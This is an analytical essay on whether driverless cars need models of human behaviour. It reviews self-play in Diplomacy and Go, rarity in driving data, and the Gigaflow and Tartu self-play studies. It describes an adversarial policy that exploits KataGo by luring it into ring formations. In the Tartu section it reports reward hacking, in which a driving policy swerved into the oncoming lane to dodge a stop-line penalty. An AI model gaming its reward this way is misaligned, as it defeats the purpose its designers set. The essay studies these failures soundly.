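The soup kitchens are small, and a few recordings cover most of what happens in them. Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all write down their moves before anyone reveals them. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk. Only one player can win outright, but players need help to make much progress. One player's army can support another player's attack on a province, but the support counts only if the two orders match exactly.

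In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play without human data. On a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But on the full game, where an average player scores one-seventh (14.3%), a single DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an older program built on human games. A single SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored 1.1%.

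DORA was thus very strong among other DORAs and slightly below average elsewhere. The researchers then trained it again from a different random start. One copy from either run, placed among six from the other, scored only 3% to 8%. This is what we would expect from the passing game, and it suggests that each run had settled on its own conventions.

The following year, much of the same team found a way to keep self-play close to human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used an anchor policy, meaning a policy copied from human data towards which a self-play learner is pulled during training. If τ is the anchor, π the learner's policy and u(π) its expected payoff, the learner tries to maximise

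u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies and λ sets the strength of the pull. For fixed payoffs Q(a), the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). An action that people never take stays at zero however well it pays, and among the actions they do take, the better-paying ones become more likely.

In the passing game, suppose people keep left 90% of the time, λ is 0.5, and the learner starts by choosing each side half the time. Against a copy of itself, left and right then both score 0.5 on average, so the learner copies the anchor and keeps left 90% of the time. Against a copy that does the same, left scores 0.9 and right scores 0.1. The odds in favour of left rise from 9 to 9 × exp(0.8/0.5), or about 45, and the learner keeps left 98% of the time. The human data determined which convention it learned,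 and self-play made it follow that convention more reliably than the people in the data did.

The team entered two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six human players and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | anchor, stronger pull | 27% |
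| Diplodocus-Low | anchor, weaker pull | 26% |
| BRBot | trained to play well against a copy of human players | 23% |
| DORA | none | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't clearly show whether Diplodocus or BRBot is stronger, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. DORA came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

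Starting from human data and then training through unconstrained self-play was not enough. A program trained that way scored 15% against a mixed group of other programs, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Programs without an anchor to human play drifted further from it as training continued.

### Losing at Go to a weak player

So far the pattern supports Cohen, because self-play works without a human model in competitive games but works less well when people have to cooperate. Go complicates this. It is a two-player zero-sum game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. Both players can see the whole board, and programs have been far better than people at Go for years.

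In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, so the adversary learned to exploit KataGo instead of to play well. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs.

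The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. More computing time helped a little, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a home computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

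This doesn't contradict von Neumann's theorem. The theorem's guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium strategy, which has a good reply in every position, while self-play in a game as large as Go produces an approximation that is good in the positions that come up during training. Two copies of a strong program rarely build such rings, so self-play provides little training in judging them. DORA, which beat the best human players at two-player Diplomacy, had similar weaknesses. A program trained specifically to exploit it won about 86% of games, even when DORA used extra search.

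Extra practice protected KataGo against the original adversary but not against later ones. KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that adversary further and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They next put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new adversary won 81% of games against the resulting version, but only 4% when KataGo searched more deeply. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to another ring attack.

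Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People find every variation equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn them more or less separately. Changing the network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore some kinds of position.

### Where this leaves human behaviour

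The games support part of Cohen's ranking, but for a slightly different reason than Cohen gave. A chess program can do without a model of people because an opponent's unexpected move cannot push a sound strategy below the value of the game, not because human players are simple or unimportant. Driving offers no such guarantee, so success at chess, Dota 2 or Stratego is weak evidence that self-play alone could produce a good driver.

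However, the conventions that self-play failed to learn in the kitchens and in Diplomacy appear in nearly every game people play, and modest amounts of human data were enough to teach them. The same should hold for keeping left or stopping behind a line, which appear throughout recordings of traffic. These experiments show that a driving policy needs some human model for ordinary coordination, but they provide little evidence about rare behaviour. The best support for Cohen's view comes from conventions that are also rare, such as a police officer's signals, which neither self-play nor recordings are likely to teach.

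Go is a problem for the claim that driving is hard because of people. KataGo failed because it misevaluated an unusual arrangement of stones, in a game with fixed rules and no hidden information. The failure did not come from a wrong prediction of a person's intentions or from missing information about a human custom. If a policy can fail that badly with no human model involved, a driverless car that fails in an unusual scene has not necessarily failed because the scene included a person.

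The Go attack may overstate the risk in driving, because the adversary was searching for a weakness, while most road users are not trying to make a driverless car crash. Despite KataGo's many users, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited that weakness since the program's release in 2019. But a large fleet will still meet some of its weak spots by chance, and the remedy that worked on the original ring attack suggests that fixing one may leave close variants untouched.

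## The view that rarity is the obstacle, with or without people

On the main rival to Cohen's view, a driverless car that stalls in front of a police officer fails, as KataGo does, because its training hardly ever included the situation. Officers directing traffic, a sofa in the fast lane and a horse on a slip road are all hard to handle because they are rare. People appear in many of the difficult cases only because roads are full of people.

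If rarity is the obstacle, with or without people, a better model of human behaviour would solve only part of the problem, while any method that learns more from a few examples would help with all of it.

### The curse of rarity

Engineers often blame the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the problem is the combination of rarity and variety in dangerous events, whatever the shape of the tail. These events seldom happen, and they can vary enormously with the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Most driving data therefore contain almost no information about them, which Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". They give two examples of how danger arises, a car failing to identify an object and a car wrongly predicting a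 pedestrian's movement, and treat both in the same way.

The curse of rarity affects perception as much as prediction. In safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for handling unbalanced data work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one. A crash may also require several errors in a row, which is much rarer than a single error. For example, misidentifying an object in one camera frame is usually harmless, but misidentifying it in 20 consecutive frames may not be.

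Progress makes the problem worse, because a car that crashes half as often provides half as many crashes to learn from.

### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a car has a one-in-a-million chance per kilometre of meeting a load that has fallen off a lorry. A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres will average ten such encounters, and will usually have between 4 and 16.

Ten examples might be enough if fallen loads were all alike. But suppose the tail contains 1,000 kinds of event, each as rare as a fallen load. The fleet meets one of them every 1,000 kilometres, or 10,000 events in total, but still has only about ten examples of each kind. A policy that had to learn each kind separately would have too few examples of each. So how much a policy can learn about one kind of event from another may matter more than how far the fleet drives.

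It also takes a lot of driving to show that an event is rare. If its rate is p per kilometre, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is about e^(−pd). Setting this to 5% gives

d = ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

so a fleet needs 3 million kilometres without the event to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. If the event happens once along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

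The distances are much longer for deaths. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier and longer version of their paper, estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would have one fatal event per 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet does better would take 300 million miles (about 480 million kilometres) without a death. That is more than Baidu's robotaxis had driven by October 2026, and a strict tester would restart the count after every major software change.

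Liu and Feng describe a "dilemma zone", in which cars are not yet safe enough for wide deployment but need wide deployment to supply the data that would make them safer. Robotaxi fleets have grown much larger since they wrote, which eases the dilemma. Cars with human drivers can also collect data. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million crashes, so there are many events to learn from if someone can record and recognise them.

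### Why the training signal is noisy

Even when the data include rare events, a neural network may learn little from them. Training processes examples in batches. It calculates how small changes to the parameters would improve the result for each example, then changes the parameters in the average direction for the batch. If one example in a million shows a fallen load and a batch holds 1,000 examples, 999 batches out of 1,000 include no fallen load, but their ordinary examples still change the parameters.

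Liu and Feng work out how much noise this adds. Let ρ be the share of examples that are rare and important, and suppose the pushes from ordinary examples average out to zero. Counting every ordinary example as zero would then leave the average push unchanged but make it much steadier. If rare and ordinary examples also push equally hard, then

variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with rare examples only

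For a one-in-a-million event, the ordinary examples multiply the variance by at least a million. The paper calls this growth exponential because it defines rarity as the number of zeros in 1/ρ, but an event that is ten times rarer produces only ten times the variance.

The assumptions fit best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random and every example shifts them. None of the assumptions involves people, so the same calculation applies to networks that recognise objects, forecast pedestrians' movements or choose when to brake.

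The obvious remedy is to train only on the rare events, which requires first deciding which events count. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also needs near misses to learn which actions prevented a crash.

### Drawing rare events more often

In a simulator, testers can make a rare event as common as they like. Importance sampling lets them do this without distorting the result. If an event has probability p in real traffic and the tester draws it with probability q, each draw is weighted by p/q.

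Suppose a car fails in half of its encounters with fallen loads, and a tester who doesn't know this wants to estimate its failure rate per kilometre to within about 10%. That takes around 100 failures, and so about 200 fallen loads. In ordinary simulated traffic, where one in a million one-kilometre runs includes a fallen load, the tester needs about 200 million runs. If 1% of runs include a fallen load, about 20,000 runs are enough, which is 10,000 times fewer. The tester then weights each failure by the ratio of the two frequencies, 0.000001/0.01 or one ten-thousandth, and the estimate is about as accurate as before.

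This works only if the tester knows the event's true frequency. If loads fall three times as often as the tester thinks, the estimated failure rate is a third of the true rate, and further runs will not correct it.

The saving can also disappear in complicated scenes, because the weights for separate details multiply. If a tester changes the frequency of 50 independent details and each change raises the variance by a fifth, the variance rises by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000. That would cancel nearly all of the gain in the example. Liu and Feng say this is why most tests based on importance sampling have covered only simple scenarios.

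Keeping the weights during training makes the signal less noisy, but a fallen load still counts for only a millionth of the training objective. Dropping them makes fallen loads count for more, but the policy may become worse at ordinary driving.

### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described progress on self-driving systems as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and so on. "Every single nine is the same amount of work", Karpathy said. This would explain why Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and still considered self-driving far from finished 11 years later. Karpathy roughly guessed that the Tesla team got through two or three nines in five years. The remaining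 work was in "different pockets of behavior that need patching", which could involve either people or objects such as fallen sofas.

The rule may be too optimistic if the work consists of collecting data. Suppose the error rate falls in proportion to T^(−α), where T is the number of examples. Each extra nine then multiplies the data needed by 10^(1/α), which is 10 if α is 1 and 10 billion if α is 0.1. The effort per nine can stay constant only if a team keeps finding ways to multiply its useful data.

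In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that α could be as low as 0.1 for driving. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They attribute the low value to rarity combined with the fact that most situations have several correct answers. Suppose half the recorded drivers at a junction pass a parked van on the left and half wait behind it. A policy that gives each option a probability of one half is already correct, but each new recording still pushes it towards the option that driver chose.

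These pushes cancel out on average, but they leave a random drift of about √(T/d) after T examples, where d is the number of dimensions over which the noise spreads. A consistent lesson from an event with probability p adds up to about pT. The lesson stands out from the noise when

p × √(Td) > 1, or T > 1/(dp²)

With d at 1,000 and p at one in a million, the network needs a billion examples, about 1,000 of which show the event. If the event is ten times rarer, it needs 100 billion examples, about 10,000 of which show the event. The network therefore needs to see a rarer event more times.

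Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the r-th most common kind of rare event has a probability proportional to r^(−β), as word frequencies in a language roughly do. The error rate then falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −α, where α = (β − 1)/(2β). This gives α = 0.25 for β = 2 and α = 0.1 for the heavier tail with β = 1.25. With α = 0.1, cutting errors from 1% to 0.01% would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

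That number should not be taken too seriously. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models to show that such slow progress is realistic, and put its exponent below 0.1. But the 2022 Chinchilla paper fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, after separating out the error that no amount of data removes. At 0.28, the same improvement would take about 14 million times as much data, which is much less than that number implies but still far too much to collect.

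The proof also concerns a small network with one hidden layer, in which the correct answer for each rare event can be chosen at random, so learning about one event reveals nothing about the answer for another. Learning is easier in real driving, because a policy that has learned to steer round a mattress has probably learned something about steering round a sofa. The argument convincingly explains why ordinary data can overwhelm the training signal from rare events, but it is much less convincing as a forecast of how much data driving needs. The argument also leads directly to a tool that Mobileye has built.

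### More data of the same kind

Waymo's results on scaling are more encouraging. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The forecasting loss fell steadily as they used more computing power, C, and followed the curve

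L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing power does not lower. For the best use of ten times the computing power, the model should grow about 4.3-fold and the number of examples about 2.8-fold.

They then adapted the models to drive a car along a route in 30-second simulations, with a mixture of replayed and reacting traffic. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computing power grew, on scenes the team had picked for interest and variety. This is good evidence that better forecasting scores do carry over to driving.

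It provides less evidence about the tail, however. The measure of failure combines crashes with differences in pace, and Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a law for driving performance. They don't know whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic or the limits of their data and of the scene features their models receive. Uninteresting behaviour such as driving straight dominates their recordings, which they suggest may be why their best models need so much data for their size.

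In one side experiment, models trained only on the movements of surrounding road users also learned to predict the movements of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving. A fleet can therefore easily collect more data from the traffic around it and learn something from rare events that happen to other drivers.

Other experiments found that ordinary data soon stop helping. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), an imitation policy nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), a policy trained on a random tenth of over 14,000 hours of Waymo driving did as well as one trained on all of it. In a random sample of the scenes, about half had no other moving road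 user, and in another quarter nobody came near enough to matter.

### Searching for the hard examples

To find recordings that would add something new to training, Bronstein and colleagues trained a second model to predict how difficult a scene was. Waymo already tested new driving software by simulating it on recorded scenes, so the team used those results as labels. The simulations led to a collision or near miss in 5,600 scenes and did not in 80,000. The team then used the model to score more than 5 million ten-second scenes and trained driving policies on different selections of them.

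| Training scenes | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| A tenth, with hard scenes gradually favoured | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Failures include collisions and leaving the road or the planned route. The policy trained only on the hardest scenes did much better on hard test scenes but was worse at following the route in easy ones. Starting with a normal mixture and gradually favouring hard scenes gave the best overall result, with about 15% fewer collisions than training on everything. This is a useful gain from a tenth of the data, but it is far short of the tenfold reduction in failures needed for an extra nine of reliability.

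Mobileye's approach adds language to the search. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, begin with a motorcyclist who has fallen off and is lying in the road. Such a scene is too rare to affect the average loss much, so training has little reason to fix it. They propose to minimise the loss on the worst kind of scene instead:

minimise over policies the maximum over scenarios s of (average loss over variations of s)

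Averaging within a scenario keeps the method from giving too much weight to mislabelled images and freak events, which can badly degrade methods that focus on the single worst example.

An AI agent called Meteor looks for the scenarios. It examines a failure and proposes a cause in words, for example that the system misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of footage with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and checks whether the system does unusually badly on the results. If so, those scenes go into training. When there is too little footage, a generative model makes more.

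The idea is sensible, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua publish no measured results. The method also misses any failure the agent cannot describe, and an agent that can't interpret a road worker's gesture may be unable to describe what went wrong.

### Making rare events count for more

Engineers can also change how much each example affects training. Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy with both imitation and rewards. Imitation shaped the policy only in situations that the recordings covered, while the rewards also shaped it elsewhere. All the policies they compared got worse as scenes became harder, but the combined one got worse most slowly. In one difficult scene, a pedestrian was getting out of a double-parked car. The policy trained by imitation alone drove too close and had a collision, while the combined policy left more room. It may have done so without predicting the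 pedestrian's movements any better, since leaving room helps whatever the pedestrian does.

In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) kept imitation learning but gave rare frames more weight in training. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text, may reason in words, and outputs driving actions. Hard braking occurs in about 1.5% of their frames and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%. They gave such frames up to 15 times the normal weight, then rescaled all the weights to average 1. If hard-braking frames got the maximum weight and all others the normal weight, hard braking's share of the total weight would rise from 1.5% to about 19%. They also trained the model to report the colour of the traffic light and the position of the stop line.

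With both changes, the share of red-light cases in which the planned path crossed the stop line too early fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Training on lights and stop lines without the new weights also gave 6.8%, so there is no sign that the weights reduced red-light errors. They did seem to help with smoother driving, as the error in speed at the stop line was smallest when the team used both changes. The team got all of these results by comparing planned paths with recordings, without running the policy on the road or in simulation.

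Hard braking is also far more common than the events that worry Liu and Feng. Multiplying the weight of a one-in-a-million event by 15 still gives it only 15 millionths of the total weight. As Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge, reweighting cannot produce a behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

### Training against an attacker

A simulator can create dangerous situations that are missing from recordings. In 2023 Liu, Feng and others introduced dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains simulated drivers to test a driverless car by behaving dangerously around it. Most moments in traffic contain no information about how to cause a crash, so the method learns only from those that a safety metric marks as critical. They report that this greatly reduces the noise in the training signal. However, they designed the method to speed up testing rather than to improve the car's driving.

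*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method that trains the attacker and the car together. It treats them as players in a zero-sum game:

1. A model of normal traffic proposes several paths for another vehicle in a recorded scene.
2. A quick calculation estimates how much reward the car would get against each path, based on how it has recently driven there.
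3. The simulator picks a path, favouring those that would cost the car the most, and the car practises against it.
4. Further training makes the attacker more likely to propose damaging paths, and the cycle repeats as the car improves.

Ideally, the attacker chooses a path Y with a probability proportional to

prior(Y) × exp(−J(Y)/τ)

where prior(Y) is the path's probability in normal traffic, J(Y) is the car's expected reward and τ controls how aggressive the attacker is. This has the same form as the formula for the anchored learner in Diplomacy, with normal traffic as the anchor. If τ is too small, the attacker always picks the worst case and overwhelms the car before it can learn.

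The researchers averaged results across six reinforcement learning algorithms. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 22% to 27% of scenes against three kinds of attacker they had not trained with, compared with 31% to 37% for policies trained on replayed traffic. The ADV-0 policies also crashed less in ordinary replayed scenes (15.9% versus 20.9%). In dangerous or unusual scenes taken from real recordings, with traffic that reacted, they had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for the replay-trained policies. Training two imitation-based planners against ADV-0's attacker cut their crashes by 26% and 23%.

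These are large improvements, and the last two tests suggest that practice against invented attacks helps with real ones. But the crash rates are still far too high for a real car, and the simulator contains simplified objects instead of camera images. These results also don't show whether the attackers drive like real people. The attackers can cut in or brake suddenly, but they only choose paths, so they never signal by hand.

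### Equally rare but not equally hard

The strongest evidence for the rarity view would come from comparing equally rare events with and without people, but none of these experiments makes that comparison. Waymo's difficulty score, for instance, doesn't separate a hard scene with a cyclist from a hard scene with a narrow gap.

Counting every scene with a person in it would overstate the support for Cohen's view. The fallen motorcyclist and the pedestrian with hidden legs are both people, but the system's problem is recognising them. Once it has, a coarse model of human behaviour is enough, because stopping in time doesn't require knowing what a fallen motorcyclist intends. Better recognition of rare shapes would help with these people in the same way as with fallen loads.

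However, the remedies for rarity work better for objects than for people who react. Engineers can teach a policy about sofas by putting a simulated sofa in a thousand places, in rain or at night, and it will lie there whatever the car does. A driver reversing up a slip road may stop, swerve or speed up when the car brakes, and simulating this requires a model of human behaviour. That model must be very accurate. Liu and Feng note that an error of one in 10,000 in the probability of a behaviour would be small for most purposes, but is unacceptable when the dangerous events have a probability of one in a million. The error is then 100 times larger than the probability of those events. So rarity may explain why all these events are hard to learn from recordings, but some are also hard to simulate because they involve people who react.

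Human learners pose a problem for both views, because rare events are a serious obstacle only to a learner that needs many examples of each. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, while Waymo's scaling experiments used 447,000 hours of recordings. A new driver has probably never encountered a sofa on a motorway or an officer waving traffic through a red light, but will usually cope with either.

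## The view that self-play can replace most human data

Recordings of traffic contain few examples of rare situations, but a simulator can produce as many as its owners can afford. Programs mastered chess and Stratego by playing against themselves, and some researchers think a program can learn to drive in much the same way, with little or no human data. Cohen's hypothesis predicts that this approach won't work in rare situations.

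The main evidence for self-play comes from Gigaflow, a traffic simulator built by researchers at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes a driving policy trained entirely in this simulator, without recordings of human drivers.

### Ten days of practice

Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The roads come from eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors to make 128 variants. Each road user starts at a random place on the road and has to reach random destinations without crashing. The policy receives the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with the lanes, road edges and traffic lights, rather than camera or lidar data.

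One neural network controls every road user and learns from all of their experience. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, about four times as far as Baidu's robotaxis had driven by October 2026. A million kilometres costs under $5 at public cloud prices, so the whole run would cost less than $8,000.

As the policy improves, the simulated traffic becomes as uneventful as real traffic, and ordinary driving begins to swamp the rare events, the problem Liu and Feng described. Gigaflow therefore discards most of its experience. A second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward a road user can expect from its current position. An action's advantage is its estimated result minus the critic's estimate. A car driving straight along an empty road does about as well as the critic predicted, so its advantage is close to zero. Training ignores every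 step whose advantage is below about 1% of the recent maximum, which removes around 80% of the steps. This filter more than doubled the speed of training. It also produced better drivers than training without it, which left policies failing to reach up to 5% of their destinations in time.

### Careless and cautious drivers

If all the simulated drivers behaved alike, the policy would learn to cope with only one kind of driver. Gigaflow therefore gives each road user different rewards. At the start of an episode, each one draws random weights for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh acceleration and several other things. The reward for a collision, for instance, is

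−(α + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 5 metres per second, a crash costs a driver with α = 3 a total of 3.5, but costs a driver with α = 0 only 0.5. That is less than the 1 a driver earns for reaching a waypoint, so the second driver has reason to take risks.

The network receives the weights of the road user it controls, but not anyone else's weights or destination. The same network can therefore drive cautiously in one car and recklessly in the next. Some of the resulting drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The simulator also causes up to 5% of road users to be occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% to brake sharply at random moments.

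Wrong-way drivers appeared in Apple's simulator because random reward weights made driving the wrong way worthwhile. Nobody at Apple had recorded or programmed a particular wrong-way driver, so a simulator can produce behaviour its builders did not specify.

However, the policy has no memory, so it cannot recognise different kinds of drivers as a person might. For example, it cannot tell that a driver who has already swerved twice is likely to swerve again. It therefore has to choose actions that work reasonably well across the whole range of drivers it might face, which requires only a coarse model of human behaviour.

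Gigaflow also represents pedestrians as very small vehicles, with the same steering model as a car. It places everyone on the road at the start, so there are no pedestrians standing at the kerb.

### What the test results show

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier result on each. On CARLA, a simulator with long routes and staged hazards, it scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes. On nuPlan, which uses short scenes from real driving logs, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided only five.

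The paper describes the last two tests as driving among recorded human drivers, which is rather generous. The other cars started where recorded cars had been, then followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model. In Waymax, they kept to the recorded paths while the model controlled their speed. The policy therefore met real road layouts and real arrangements of traffic, but not drivers who reacted as people do.

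The nuPlan test is also easy. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, report that a planner called PDM scores 92.1 on it. PDM assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity, and it cannot change lanes. Since such a crude planner scores within two points of Gigaflow, their scores are weak evidence of how well either can model people.

About a fifth of the policy's recorded failures in CARLA involved something closer to rare human behaviour, with pedestrians or cyclists darting into the road and not reacting to the car's attempts to avoid them. The researchers attribute these failures to the benchmark's limitations and argue that a policy could avoid them only by learning that scenario too closely. Their objection is reasonable for scripted pedestrians, but real people also run into the road without looking, so the failures are still relevant to Cohen's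 hypothesis.

In simulation, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or 3 million kilometres, between incidents, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres. However, the other simulated drivers were copies of the policy, all with their weights set for safe and conservative driving. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and restored normal traffic lights. The figure shows that cautious copies drive extremely well with one another, as copies of DORA played Diplomacy well with one another.

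Comparison with recorded traffic suggests that Gigaflow's drivers are only partly human-like. On the 2023 version of Waymo's realism score, the policy scored 0.62. The real recording scored 0.72, keeping every vehicle stationary scored 0.50, and moving every vehicle at constant velocity scored 0.32. Gigaflow did well at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but its speeds were much less realistic than those of the leading models trained by imitation.

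### Conventions in the map

Self-play alone is as likely to settle on the left of the road as on the right. Gigaflow's policy keeps to the correct side because the map gives the direction of every lane and most drivers receive rewards for following that direction. The training maps include mirror images, and the policy also handles scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left.

The training therefore included the human convention, through a map and a reward instead of recordings. This should work for any convention that an engineer can write down. But Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward, and some conventions are much harder to specify than the direction of a lane.

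Without such help, self-play policies adapt too closely to driving among copies of themselves. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy that was rewarded only for reaching its destination and penalized for crashing or leaving the road. It caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Training for 100 billion steps did not close the gap, and adding rewards for comfort and lane-keeping widened it.

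They also scored the policy out of 100 on 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction. It got 59 among copies of itself, 45 among rule-driven cars and 37 in log replay. It did far better than PDM, which got 24 among the rule-driven cars and 21 in log replay. Self-play had taught the policy to negotiate busy traffic, but it did so best among its own copies. Distelzweig and colleagues regard Gigaflow's varied drivers as a good solution, though one that requires an enormous amount of practice and a careful choice of the range of rewards.

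### An attempt in Estonia

Researchers at the University of Tartu want to use self-play to train a policy for a real car in their city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a first attempt. They broadly followed Gigaflow, but trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They tried a simple network and a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's network and got far less practice than Gigaflow's 9,500 simulated years of driving.

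| Test (score out of 100) | Gigaflow | Tartu, simple network (630 years) | Tartu, Transformer (57 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The low CARLA scores came more from cars taking wrong turnings, getting stuck or breaking traffic rules than from collisions. The Transformer policy hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely there as Gigaflow did.

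Some of the rule-breaking was reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In training, a car lost points if it touched the stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the Transformer policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of it. This caused about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines entering a junction differently. As far as the researchers could tell, Gigaflow treated red lights in much the same way, yet its policy ran very few of them.

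The policies also relied too much on others to give way. When a car pulled out to pass a stationary vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both drivers braked and then waited indefinitely. A human driver would usually back up or wave the other through.

A more revealing test involved 63 scenes in which one copy of the Transformer policy approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. How the copies avoided each other had almost nothing to do with who had priority. This behaviour would be dangerous among people, because a driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

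The policy treated pedestrians in a similarly unfamiliar way. It stopped in 39% of scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in only 14%, drove behind them in 71% and cut in front in the remaining 15%. Passing close behind someone is efficient in the Tartu simulator, where pedestrians follow fixed paths, but a real pedestrian might hesitate or step back.

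These results do not test Gigaflow fairly, because the networks were smaller and had much less training. The researchers also left out a reward for giving way, because they had not found a general rule for deciding whether a car had done so. But the difficulty of writing that rule is a reason to use human data, which contain many examples of people giving way. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding such data to self-play.

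### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data self-play needs. Their method, "spiced" self-play, uses an anchor policy, as Diplodocus did in Diplomacy. They trained a small imitator on recordings of people driving Waymo cars by hand, then froze it and used it as the anchor for a new policy that learned by self-play.

Training minimises

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × average of D(τ‖π)

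where π is the learner's policy and θ stands for its parameters. The first term is the loss from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and pushes the policy towards more reward. In the second term, τ is the anchor and λ is 0.075. For a given situation,

D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) × log(τ(a)/π(a))

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The average covers the situations that the learner itself reaches, so the anchor influences its behaviour even where there are no recordings.

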